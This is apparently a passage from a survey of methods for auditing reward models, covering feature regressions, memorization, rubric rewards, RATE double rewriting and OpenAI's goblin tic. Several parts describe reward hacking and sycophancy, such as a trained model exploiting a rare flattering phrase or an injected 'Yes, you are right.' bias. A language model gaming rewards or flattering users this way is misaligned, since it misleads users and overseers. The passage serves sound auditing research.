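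Suppose four answers to one prompt score 1, 3, 3 and 5, and only the last two contain a bulleted list. The average is 3, so the squared deviations are 4, 0, 0 and 4, which add up to 8. A regression on the presence of a list predicts 2 for the answers without one and 4 for the answers with one. Each prediction is off by 1, so the squared errors add up to 4 and R² is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. R² would be 1 if the features predicted every score exactly, and 0 if they did no better than guessing the average.

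### Feature imprints

Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label the last response of every conversation in hh-rlhf, Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 preference pairs. Most labels answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether the response was helpful, harmless or eloquent, but sentiment could be negative, neutral or positive. They then regressed the scores of a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, on these labels.

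Each coefficient is called a "feature imprint". Harmlessness had an imprint of 2.09, so a response labelled harmless scored on average 2.09 points higher than a harmful one with the same prompt and the same other labels. The scores ranged from −8.5 to 6.2.

OpenAssistant had also released an earlier version of the reward model, which it trained on three other datasets but not on hh-rlhf. Comparing the two versions gives an idea of what the hh-rlhf data changed.

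| Label | Imprint without hh-rlhf | Imprint with hh-rlhf |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| Sentiment, per step towards positive | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Refuses the request | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| Coherent | 0.23 | −0.38 |
| Breaks someone's privacy | 0.50 | −1.10 |

Anthropic collected hh-rlhf to make chatbots helpful and harmless, and most of the changes fit that aim. Raters did not dislike coherent responses, even though the imprint for coherence is negative. GPT-4 Turbo labelled 87% of the chosen responses coherent and 80% of the rejected ones. Helpful responses are nearly always coherent, so the negative coefficient probably reflects the unusual responses that are coherent without being any more helpful.

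The list also lacks a measure of length. If longer responses tend to get the labels "helpful" and "eloquent", the imprints of those two features include some of the reward for length.

Revel and colleagues do not report an R², and the size of the imprints is a poor substitute because it doesn't reflect how common each feature is. Breaking privacy and being helpful have imprints of almost the same size, −1.10 and 1.08, but only about 1% of responses break someone's privacy, while 74% are helpful. A yes-or-no feature contributes roughly its squared imprint times p(1 − p) to the variance, where p is the share of responses that have it. That gives 0.01 for privacy and 0.22 for helpfulness, about twenty times as much.

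### When the reward model and the raters disagree

In 26% of the pairs, the reward model gave the higher score to the response the rater had rejected, even though it had trained on this dataset. The earlier version did so in 43%. The improvement was uneven, since in 8% of all pairs the later version disagreed with the rater where the earlier one had agreed.

Some of these disagreements are not faults in the reward model. GPT-4 Turbo gave both responses the same labels for helpfulness and harmlessness in 73% of pairs, which suggests that the responses in many pairs were similarly helpful and harmless. When its labels favoured one response, they matched the rater's choice in 86% of pairs where both reward models agreed with the rater, but in only 34% of pairs where both disagreed with the rater. The later reward model was also more likely to disagree with the rater when the rejected response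 was eloquent or harmless, or when the chosen one was sexually explicit or manipulative.

One explanation for the disagreement is that the raters sometimes chose carelessly and the reward model learned the dataset's overall pattern better than its individual labels. Another is that GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model, both built from language models, misjudge helpfulness in the same way. Revel and colleagues think noisy pairs explain part of the disagreement and suggest that the two models may represent these features similarly.

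### Rewriting the responses

The researchers also tested whether surface wording could change a ranking. They instructed Mistral 7B, another language model, to rewrite a random 1% of the pairs (about 1,600), changing only vocabulary and grammar and keeping the meaning and intensity of every sentence. The reward model's agreement with the raters fell from 74% to 71%.

Rewriting made some responses more or less positive in tone, although nobody had asked for this. Revel and colleagues had the rewritten texts labelled again and kept the pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels had not changed. They then tested twelve kinds of label change, covering sentiment, eloquence and coherence. The reward model was significantly more likely to switch from agreeing with the rater to disagreeing when the chosen response had become less positive or the rejected response had become more positive. These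 results suggest that the reward model favours a positive tone enough to reverse some of its rankings.

The size of the effect is unclear. The paper reports that each change raised the odds of a switch by 12–13%, but its margins of error are smaller than a logistic regression on 1,600 pairs could produce. If the coefficients are instead changes in probability, the increases are about 12 and 10 percentage points, a much larger effect.

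The sentiment labels are also unreliable. Revel and colleagues had two smaller language models label a sample of the data. The smaller models' labels for harmlessness and coherence largely matched GPT-4 Turbo's, but their labels for sentiment and eloquence were in some cases entirely uncorrelated with GPT-4 Turbo's. The rewriting result therefore depends on what one model labels as a positive tone.

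### Which pairs does a reward model memorize?

Verhoeven and colleagues do report R², though for a different quantity, counterfactual memorization. This is how much better a reward model ranks a preference pair when that pair was in its training data.

The researchers drew 25 random subsets of PRISM and trained a reward model on each, always starting from the same one-billion-parameter Llama model. They did the same with Community Alignment. Each pair appeared in 20 of the 25 subsets. They kept all of a person's pairs together so a reward model could not learn someone's tastes from their other choices.

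In an invented example, the 20 reward models that trained on a pair give the chosen response an average 90% chance of winning, while the five that did not train on it give 40%. The memorization score is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. If the averages were 95% and 93%, the score would be only 0.02, because the reward models could rank the pair correctly from what they had learned elsewhere.

Verhoeven and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict these numbers from the feature differences between the chosen and rejected responses. They used 84 text features:

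- 28 for emotion
- 23 for conversational moves, such as apologizing or giving an opinion
- 16 for behaviours such as complying, refusing or hedging
- nine for length, complexity and variety of vocabulary
- four for politeness
- three for sycophancy
- one for how far the chatbot presents itself as human

The table shows R² on pairs that the researchers had kept out of the network's training.

| Predicted quantity | PRISM | Community Alignment |
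|---|---|---|
| Probability of a correct ranking, pair in training data | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Probability of a correct ranking, pair unseen | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Memorization score | 0.39 | 0.33 |

The network explained about half of what a reward model rewards, but it did not use text features alone. Its inputs also included facts that are not in the text, such as the rater's education, how much more the rater liked the chosen response and, for PRISM, which language model had written each response. An auditor who had only the texts would probably get lower figures than those in the table. The paper gives no R² for the 84 text features together, and its figures for smaller groups are hard to interpret. On unseen PRISM pairs, the group containing length had one of the largest influences on the network's predictions, yet its R² on its own was zero.

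The network also predicted whether a reward model would rank a pair correctly, rather than what scores it would give. The two are related, because the probability of a correct ranking comes from the difference between the scores. But score differences of 4 and 8 give probabilities of 98.2% and 99.97%, so once one response is clearly ahead, the probability barely changes as the difference grows. Every feature difference was also calculated as chosen minus rejected, so the inputs depend on the rater's choice. An auditor who wants to know what raises a score can't assume that the same R² would apply.

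### Falling back on length and compliance

The reward models did well on unseen pairs when the chosen response was longer or more complex, or when it complied with the request and the rejected one did not. They did much worse when the rater had preferred a shorter response or a refusal. They ranked such a pair considerably better after training on it. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models had learned to favour length and compliance as a general rule and memorized the exceptions.

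An audit of a reward model's own training data will tend to understate its preference for length, because the model has memorized many short chosen responses and so ranks them correctly. The OpenAssistant audit used training data and may have this problem. The responses that a language model writes during its own training are new to the reward model, so it can only apply its general rule to them.

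In PRISM, emotion and politeness had less influence than length or compliance. In Community Alignment, emotion had about as much influence as length and complexity, and more than the group of behaviours that includes compliance. The three sycophancy features together contributed little, except that the reward models ranked unseen pairs less accurately when only the chosen response accepted the user's framing of a question without challenging it. The models apparently had not learned a general preference for such responses, even though some raters had chosen them.

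The reward models also improved most on the easy pairs, where the rater strongly preferred one response. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this wasteful, since an ideal reward model would use general rules for obvious cases and memorize the difficult ones. For PRISM, the training procedure may partly explain the result, because it took the strength of the rater's preference into account.

Some of the explained variance came from how the datasets were made. In Community Alignment, the reward models did markedly worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people were recruited in a second round, and the researchers found no difference in their topics or English ability that would explain the result. A predictor like this can raise R² without revealing anything about human preferences in general.

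A smaller rerun on PRISM with a three-billion-parameter model gave similar results. All of these findings are associations, because the researchers did not change the features to test their effects.

### What could be in the unexplained half?

Suppose an auditor regresses a reward model's scores on a good list of text features and gets an R² of 0.5. The R² is the same whether the unexplained half of the variance comes from quality, which the model's makers want it to reward, or from a bias that the auditor forgot to list. In the example at the start of this section, two answers had a list and two didn't, and within each pair one answer scored two points higher than the other. The unexplained half is quality if the higher-scoring answer was the accurate one each time, and bias if it was the one that flattered the user.

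The unexplained half could also be noise, mainly from the auditor's measurements. Unlike human raters, a trained reward model gives practically the same score every time it is run on the same text. If a reward model scored only thoroughness, and half the variance in the auditor's measure of thoroughness were error, R² would be 0.5 even with no feature missing from the list.

Noise also arises when researchers average over several training runs, because no two runs are identical. Verhoeven and colleagues had only five reward models for each unseen pair, and they say this alone might explain why their features did not predict more.

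Finally, an explanation may use the right features but the wrong equation. A reward model's score might rise with answer length up to 300 words and fall after that. A straight line would fit these scores badly, even though length completely determines them.

R² also depends on the responses in the sample. In another invented example, a reward model adds a length score and an unrelated accuracy score. If both vary equally, length explains 50% of the variance. For the same reward model, the figure drops to 20% if the auditor picks responses whose lengths vary half as much, measured by the standard deviation, and rises to 80% if they vary twice as much. A modest R² for length in PRISM, where responses are short, would therefore be weak evidence about longer answers.

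A high R² can be misleading too. Suppose one response in a thousand contains a certain flattering phrase, and the phrase adds 3 points to the score. If scores have a standard deviation of 2, the phrase accounts for about 0.2% of the variance, and an auditor could leave it off the list and still report an R² of 0.95. But a language model in training could learn to gain 3 points on every response by including the phrase. R² gives almost no weight to rare features, which reward hacking often exploits.

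Even the half of the reward model's behaviour that the features explain may need further explanation, since a label such as "helpful" may predict the score only because the labeller and the reward model make the same error.

An auditor can narrow down what accounts for the unexplained remainder. Adding an independent check of factual accuracy to the regression shows how much of it reflects accuracy. Labelling a sample twice gives a rough estimate of how much is measurement error. Reading the responses whose scores were furthest from the prediction may reveal a feature that nobody had listed.

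### Building the reward from named behaviours

Developers can also avoid the problem by building a reward model with no unexplained part. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) calculated the reward as a weighted sum of scores on a rubric, which is a list of named behaviours. The rubric scores explain all of the reward, so R² is 1 by construction.

The researchers started from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, a long document about how the models should behave. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn it into 329 items, each with a definition and a scoring scale. Each item had to describe a single behaviour so that its weight would have a clear meaning. For example, overly harsh feedback and overly soft feedback are separate items. The researchers used only 89 of the items because many rarely applied to the prompts in the experiments.

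They then set the weights with AI feedback instead of human ratings. A language model scored responses on the 89 items, then read the constitution and ranked the same responses by how well they followed it. The researchers chose the weights that best reproduced the rankings, using an extension of the Bradley-Terry model. They did this with each of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, which gave them three reward models.

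The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, yet the sycophancy item got a positive weight in the reward model based on Gemma's rankings. The weight was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Anyone reading the list of weights could see this incentive, whereas in an ordinary reward model it would have been spread over millions or billions of learned numbers.

A positive weight doesn't prove that Gemma favoured sycophancy itself. The researchers estimated 89 weights from about 800 rankings, and some of the items overlap, so the weight on the sycophancy item may reflect something else, such as warmth. This uncertainty matters less here than in an audit of an ordinary reward model. When an auditor regresses that model's scores on text features, a confounded coefficient may describe an incentive that doesn't exist. A rubric-based reward model computes its reward from the weights,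 so a positive weight on sycophancy gives a sycophantic response a higher reward than an otherwise identical one, whatever the reason for the weight.

Gaebler and colleagues could therefore correct it directly by adding a penalty for sycophancy to the reward. They used the new reward to pick the best of several responses to each prompt, and trained the language models on those responses. They then asked each model to rate a piece of writing, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. With a stronger penalty, the gap between the two ratings shrank substantially in all three models. It also shrank for written arguments, although the training data contained only poems and mathematical solutions. Some of the gap remained, partly because of errors in scoring the sycophancy item.

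Changing other weights mostly had the expected effects. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal arguments made responses more conservative. Raising the weight on helpfulness made responses more helpful, but also more harmful when the request was dangerous.

A fixed list also limits what a reward model can learn from biased data. In one experiment, a language model recommended one of two jobs to a person with a male or female name. The researchers altered more and more of the preference data to favour the job that matched the gender stereotype. Language models trained with ordinary reward models became much more likely to recommend stereotypical jobs. Those trained with the rubric changed little, because the rubric has an item for treating people differently by gender but none that records which gender benefits. The same restriction would stop the reward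 model from learning a legitimate preference that the rubric leaves out.

It is hard to say how much a rubric loses in this way. Gaebler and colleagues compared the rubrics' rankings with those of five existing reward models, including the OpenAssistant model that Revel and colleagues audited. On responses to harmful requests, the Gemma and Qwen rubrics agreed with the existing models about as well as those models agreed with each other. The GPT-OSS rubric agreed less, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.45, and agreement was lower on the other tasks. Gaebler and colleagues point out that close agreement isn't necessarily desirable, since existing reward models have their own biases.

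The grader can't tell from a single response whether a chatbot praised a poem because it was good or because the user liked it. To score sycophancy, the grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new response from the same chatbot and checks whether the chatbot's judgement has changed. Three of the 89 items work this way, so they require access to the chatbot as well as the text of its responses.

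Even when R² is 1, the item scores may also not measure what the items describe. If the language model that grades the responses gives longer ones higher scores for care, training will favour longer answers even though no item mentions length. The unexplained part is then in the item scores rather than the reward. Gaebler and colleagues warn that training could similarly optimize for behaviours missing from the rubric. Their experiments do not show how serious this is, because the experiments only selected from a fixed set of responses. A language model trained directly against the rubric would have far more opportunity to exploit grading errors.

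## Is it the feature that is rewarded, or something that comes with it?

A regression can control only for what the auditor has measured. Suppose confident answers get higher scores and are also right more often. If the auditor hasn't measured accuracy, scoring more answers will not show whether the reward model rewards confidence or accuracy.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, tested how much an incomplete list of controls matters. They scored Amazon reviews on ten LIWC categories and gave each review an artificial number of "helpful" votes, using a known formula plus random noise, so they knew the true effect of every category. They estimated the effect of one category while controlling for two of the others, then three, and so on up to nine. The estimate moved closer to the truth with each added control. By design, the regression with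 all nine controls included everything that influenced the votes, but an auditor can't be sure of that with a real reward model.

Lin and colleagues also adapt a limit on the error that omitted properties can cause:

|estimate − true effect| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

Here σ is the typical error in predicting the outcome from the measured features. ν grows when those features almost determine whether the feature under study is present, because few comparable texts then remain. C_Y and C_D describe how much the omitted properties would improve predictions of the outcome and of the feature. An auditor can estimate σ and ν from the data but has to guess C_Y and C_D. If the estimated effect is 0.3, σ is 1 and ν is 2, the true effect is certain to be positive only if C_Y × C_D is below 0.15. Controlling for more features doesn't always help, because a very detailed description of the text can raise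 ν even as it lowers σ.

A more direct remedy is possible because reward models can score any text. The auditor can change only the feature in a response, creating a counterfactual pair, and compare the scores of the two versions. If both versions are equally accurate, accuracy can't explain a difference in score, even if nobody has measured how accurate they are.

### The rewriter changes other things too

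Auditors usually have a language model write the second version, with an instruction such as "make this more positive and change nothing else". The model often makes other changes anyway, such as correcting spelling, tidying the formatting or adding a sentence. In Revel and colleagues' test, models told to change only vocabulary and grammar also changed the tone. *VoirDire* (2026), which concerns language models used as judges, divides the effect of a rewrite into parts due to the intended change, accidental changes to the content being evaluated, and other unintended changes. The unintended parts must be small compared with the intended one, but they don't have to be zero.

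Suppose a feature is worth 0.5 points, and any rewriting adds 0.3 points because the rewriter polishes the prose. A response without the feature scores 1.0. Rewriting it to add the feature raises the score to 1.8, so the feature appears to be worth 0.8. Another response already has the feature and scores 1.5. Rewriting it to remove the feature subtracts 0.5 and adds 0.3, which gives 1.3, so the feature appears to be worth only 0.2.

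The solution is to rewrite the rewritten version back again and compare the two rewrites.

| Starting response | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the feature | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| With the feature | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Both rewrites contain the polish, so it cancels out, but only if the second rewrite adds no further shift. If the second rewrite added another 0.1, the two estimates would be 0.4 and 0.6.

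If half the responses had the feature, the single-rewrite estimates would also average 0.5, but if 80% had it, they would average 0.32. Single rewriting also fails when the rewriter has more to repair in responses with the feature than in those without it.

### RATE

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed this method and presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. The name stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators. If R is the reward and Re(y, with) is response y rewritten to have the feature, the effect for each response is

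- R(Re(Re(y, without), with)) − R(Re(y, without)) if y has the feature
- R(Re(y, with)) − R(Re(Re(y, with), without)) if y lacks it

The overall estimate is the average over all responses. The averages for each group are also useful, because they can differ for real reasons. For example, adding a list to a prose response might raise the reward more than removing one from a response that already has a list would lower it.

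Reber and colleagues prove that the estimates are correct on average under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Correcting every typo is harmless, since both versions end up without typos. But if the rewriter adds ten words whenever it makes a response warmer and cuts ten whenever it makes one colder, the two versions will differ in length as well as warmth, and rewriting twice won't remove the difference in length.

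The second assumption is that the side effects add the same amount to the reward whether or not the feature is present. This would fail if polish raised the score of a confident answer more than that of a hesitant one. The researchers say these conditions are sufficient for the method to work, but don't claim that they always hold.

The researchers first tested RATE on a feature that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the typos, without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. A single rewrite therefore makes the opening vowel appear to lower the score by two points. When GPT-4o restored the vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so RATE, which compares the two rewrites, estimates an effect of zero for this review. Across the dataset,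 RATE's estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while single rewriting and a plain comparison of averages showed a growing penalty for vowels.

In a second test, a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative served as the reward model, and the feature was length. Reber and colleagues varied the share of positive reviews that were long from half to all. The plain comparison's estimate changed greatly with this share. The estimate from single rewriting stayed near zero but drifted downwards, and RATE's estimate barely changed.

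They then applied RATE to three real reward models, FsfairX, ArmoRM and one from the company NCSOFT. The plain comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. NCSOFT had designed its model to correct several suspected biases in FsfairX, including length. The RATE estimates suggest that NCSOFT's model reduced the length bias by less than the plain comparison implies, and that it may have begun to penalize complexity.

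Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mostly an artefact of plain comparisons. That conclusion applies only to length added with as little new content as GPT-4o could manage. Longer responses in ordinary data also tend to say more, and a reward model may be rewarding the extra content. The plain comparison is also a weak baseline because it has no controls and no fixed effect for each prompt, so the gap between it and RATE doesn't show how wrong a careful regression would have been.

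Double rewriting is cheap. Both rewrites of 25,000 film reviews cost about $60.

### Comparing reward models with people

Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same method to test whether a feature affects people's judgments and reward models' scores in the same way. For each of their five features, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o write an answer, rewrite it to contain more of the feature, and then rewrite that version to contain less. Each pair consisted of the two rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For vagueness, the judges were three of the researchers, because many of the questions required specialist knowledge. Four reward models, all trained on the same preference data, scored the pairs.

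The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%, so the reward models didn't favour jargon overall but chose it much more often than people did. The reward models preferred the vaguer version in about 61% of pairs. Their strongest preference was for list formatting, at 89.5%, but people liked lists about as much. A strong preference in a reward model therefore doesn't by itself show that the model's preferences differ from people's.

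The researchers also counted how often the reward models disagreed with the human majority on the same pair. Disagreement averaged 39.4% across the five features. For flattery, it was 40.6%, even though the reward models chose the flattering version only slightly less often than people did. This can happen when the models and people choose flattery at similar rates but in different pairs.

Some of this disagreement is probably noise in the human verdicts. The published agreement rates imply that all three judges agreed in only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the flattery pairs that had a majority verdict. Three coin tosses would all match 25% of the time, though this comparison is rough because judges could also declare a tie. The majority verdict on any single pair therefore means little. People tended to dislike the longer version on average across all the length pairs, and that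 average is more reliable.

The pairs may also differ in more than the named feature. In the paper's example for length, the short answer states that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health. The long one also recommends 30 minutes a day, mentions cortisol, and says that people "may experience" the benefits. A judge could react to the new facts or to the hedge.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on counterfactual pairs. For each feature, they selected preference pairs in which neither response showed it, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and left the chosen response unchanged. They made 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

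| Feature | Preference for the version with more of it | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. For lists and flattery, agreement may have worsened slightly, which the researchers attribute to overcorrection, since the reward models had not favoured either more than people did. Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

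### Other ways to build a pair

An auditor can avoid the rewriter by putting a fixed template, such as "I'm not certain, but I think", in front of every answer. The answer itself stays the same, so nothing gets corrected or polished by accident. This method suits hedging, which is worth testing because Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found continuing problems with overconfidence when they measured biases in five high-quality reward models. Templates add words, so the auditor should also try a neutral opening of the same length, such as "Here is the answer to your question". Templates also sound odd before a poem or a recipe, and a reward model may be reacting to the oddness.

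Another option is to use several rewriters. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used rewriters from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in its search for unlisted biases. If a result holds for all three, one rewriter's quirks are unlikely to explain it, but a habit that all three share still could. The OpenAI model, GPT-5 mini, also checked whether each rewrite, including its own, had added the intended feature. It judged that over 90% of rewrites had done so for 16 of 17 features. The exception, at 77%, was replacing short bullet points with long ones, which is hard to do under an instruction to keep the length about the same.

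He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to name behaviours that might explain why one response outscored another. They tested each explanation by having a rewriter add the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and remove it from the higher-scoring one. Both scores moved as predicted in only 38–48% of cases, depending on the reward model and the explainer. The test can reject true explanations, however, because rewriting can itself change the score. If a behaviour is worth 0.2 points and any rewriting adds 0.3, removing the behaviour raises the score by 0.1. In eight of nine combinations of reward model and explainer, adding a behaviour had the predicted effect more often than removing one, as one would expect if rewriting tends to raise scores.

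Researchers can also inject a bias into the training data, so that they know in advance what an audit should find. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, put the sentence "Yes, you are right." at the start of the chosen response in 80% of pairs and of the rejected response in the other 20%. They trained a reward model on these pairs, used it to train a language model, and then sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. For 92.67% of prompts, all 50 responses contained the sentence. This fell to 62.64% when they penalized the reward model for scoring responses with the sentence differently from those without it, and to 19.78% when they applied the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses. The language model had already learned the sentence from the chosen responses before this training, so the reward model was not its only source. An injected bias is a good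 test of an audit method, because a method that misses it can't be trusted to find subtler ones, but it doesn't show which biases real reward models have.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses training to address the side effects of rewriting. It places two answers under an unrelated question and labels the pair a tie, which teaches the reward model not to reward bullet points when the content is irrelevant. An auditor could also place two answers under an unrelated question. If the reward model still strongly prefers one, it must be rewarding something other than relevance.

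### Features that cannot change alone

All these methods assume that a feature could be added to or removed from a response while everything else stayed the same. For some features, this is impossible. Wang, Zhao and colleagues note that it is hard to turn a response of length 100 into a counterfactual one of length 50, and the shorter version usually has to leave something out.

Several of Reber and colleagues' published rewrites show the problem. Asked to make a response about a criminal justice degree more negative, GPT-4o changed "able to" to "unable to" in a statement about what the degree provides. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when the second rewrite reversed the change. RATE counts the 0.070 difference as an effect of sentiment, although the claim changed too. In another case, GPT-4o made a summary of anxiety treatments less helpful by reducing it to "There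 are pills and talking," and the score fell from 0.164 to 0.047. In the second rewrite, GPT-4o couldn't recover the lost information and instead asked the user for more details, which scored 0.040. RATE's estimate of the effect of helpfulness for this response is therefore slightly negative.

Certainty is a difficult case. "This drug is safe during pregnancy" and "This drug may be safe during pregnancy" make different claims, and at most one of them matches the evidence. If the hedged version scores lower, the reward model may penalize hedging in general, or it may penalize only hedges that understate strong evidence. A more careful rewriter wouldn't help, because removing the hedge changes the claim. Lin and colleagues' method assumes that the rest of the text never completely determines whether the feature is present, which excludes such cases.

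Even a small edit can change what an answer claims. He and colleagues illustrate assertiveness by changing "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You should expect around 70% accuracy", which barely changes the claim. To illustrate quantified uncertainty, they add "roughly 80–90% confidence" to the same answer. The user had supplied no such figure, so the new version makes a claim that could be false.

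An auditor can still ask a narrower question, which is whether the reward model penalizes a hedge even when the hedge is warranted. This takes questions with known answers and four versions of each response. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and a reward model gives these scores:

| | Stated flatly | With "I think, but I'm not sure" |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra (right) | 3.0 | 2.4 |
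| Sydney (wrong) | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Adding the hedge lowers the score by 0.6 points in both rows. Because the same words were added each time, their length couldn't explain a difference between the rows. A reward model that favored honest uncertainty would penalize the hedge less, or even reward it, when the answer was wrong. A language model trained to raise these scores would score higher by dropping the hedge, whether or not its answer was correct.

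## Can a text audit find a bias nobody thought to list?

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models put more and more goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. In *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026), OpenAI traced this habit to one of the models' training rewards. Scoring responses for tone, certainty and agency would not have revealed the habit. OpenAI found the cause by counting creature words, but it counted them only because an employee had already noticed them.

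### Two words on a checklist

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked ChatGPT's responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

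The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI checked where they appeared. A "Nerdy" personality, a style setting ChatGPT offered at the time with instructions to use playful language, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then looked for a reward that could explain the pattern. It compared the rewards for reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those for outputs on the same task that contained neither. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

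If the words had nothing to do with the reward, the reward would favour them in about half the datasets by chance. The 76.2% is a share of datasets, not of responses, and it doesn't show how much higher the scores were. Comparing outputs for the same task controls for differences between tasks, as a fixed effect for each prompt does, but the rest of the text can still differ. An output that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, and OpenAI wanted this reward to favour playfulness. Adding "goblin" to a finished answer might have raised its score or left it unchanged, and training could have made the word more common in either case.

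OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but the habit also spread to responses without them, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion. The company points out that later training can reinforce such a habit if developers reuse a model's outputs as training examples. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, and its training examples contained many of them. An audit of a model's current rewards could miss a habit that the model learned from an earlier model's text.

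Once OpenAI knew what to look for, it found the same problem with the words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon". Most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate. Counting words worked well, but a person had to choose the first word to count.

### Counting every word, and more than words

Counting every word might have revealed the bias without anyone listing it first. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression with only a weak connection to what the situation requires, and identifies one by testing whether a word is overrepresented compared with similar writing. An auditor could run this test on the whole vocabulary. With 50,000 words, the Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold to one in a million, but a 175% increase in a word's use across ChatGPT's traffic would probably still meet it. Many other words would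 pass too, including the names of new films and politicians. Comparing high- and low-scoring outputs for the same task would remove most of those.

Single words are still a narrow way to describe a text. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used a language model to propose patterns, such as "contains more than five list items", and write each as a one-line program that returns true or false. The model received sample texts without their labels. The programs then ran on thousands of texts, and a pattern counted only if it predicted a label in both one part of the data and a held-out part.

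The researchers designed the method for classifiers and compared it with single-word statistics on online comments labeled for toxicity. The ten words most strongly associated with a label were all insults. The method's patterns included terms for six of the eight demographic groups that the dataset's makers had marked by hand. These terms matter because a classifier can wrongly learn to treat them as signs of toxicity.

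Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the method to RewardBench 2, the successor to the RewardBench test for reward models. It found patterns in length, formatting and refusals without being set up to look for them. In one subset, long and heavily formatted responses were more often rejected. In the safety subset, the odds that a response was the chosen one were 161 times as high if it contained an apologetic refusal. In a third subset, on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns survived.

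These are patterns in the benchmark's labels, since the researchers did not run a reward model. A model trained on such data may not learn them. In one of their experiments, a pattern that multiplied the odds of a label by 10 had no reliable effect on either of the two classifiers they trained. The empty result for precise instructions could mean that there is no superficial pattern to find, or that there is one that does not fit in a one-line program. Flattery and condescension, for example, are hard to define that way.

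### Features from differences between embeddings

Movva and colleagues take the proposals from the data instead of asking a language model to guess. Their method represents each response's content as a text embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers. The analysis has four steps.

1. Embed both responses in a pair and subtract one list of numbers from the other.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder to re-express these differences with 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A positive value means that response A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that response B does.
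3. Show a language model five pairs with high values of a feature and have it describe what distinguishes the responses. Repeat this five times with different examples. A second language model applies each description to 300 other pairs, and the description that best matches the feature's values becomes its name. Drop any feature without a statistically significant match.
4. Regress the raters' choices on each named feature, with length as a control.

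Only the fourth step uses the raters' choices. The first three steps identify the dataset's measurable preferences, and the fourth identifies its expressed preferences. A developer could therefore run the first three steps before paying any raters, and generate new responses if the existing ones don't vary in the right ways.

Although the method uses a sparse autoencoder, it is a text audit because its embeddings come from a separate model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and it never examines a reward model's activations. An auditor could apply it to a reward model by replacing the raters' choices in the fourth step with the reward model's.

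On average, the features captured about two thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing, but the share varied widely between datasets. On Chatbot Arena, the features had an AUC of 0.700 and the reward model 0.716, so the features captured 93% of the improvement. On hh-rlhf, the AUCs were 0.587 and 0.789, and the features captured only 30%. A regression on all 1,536 numbers reached only 0.647 on hh-rlhf. Much of the gap therefore existed before the autoencoder reduced those numbers to 32 features.

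The method found preferences that conflict between datasets. The table shows the change in predicted win rate, in percentage points, when a response has a given feature, with length held constant.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |
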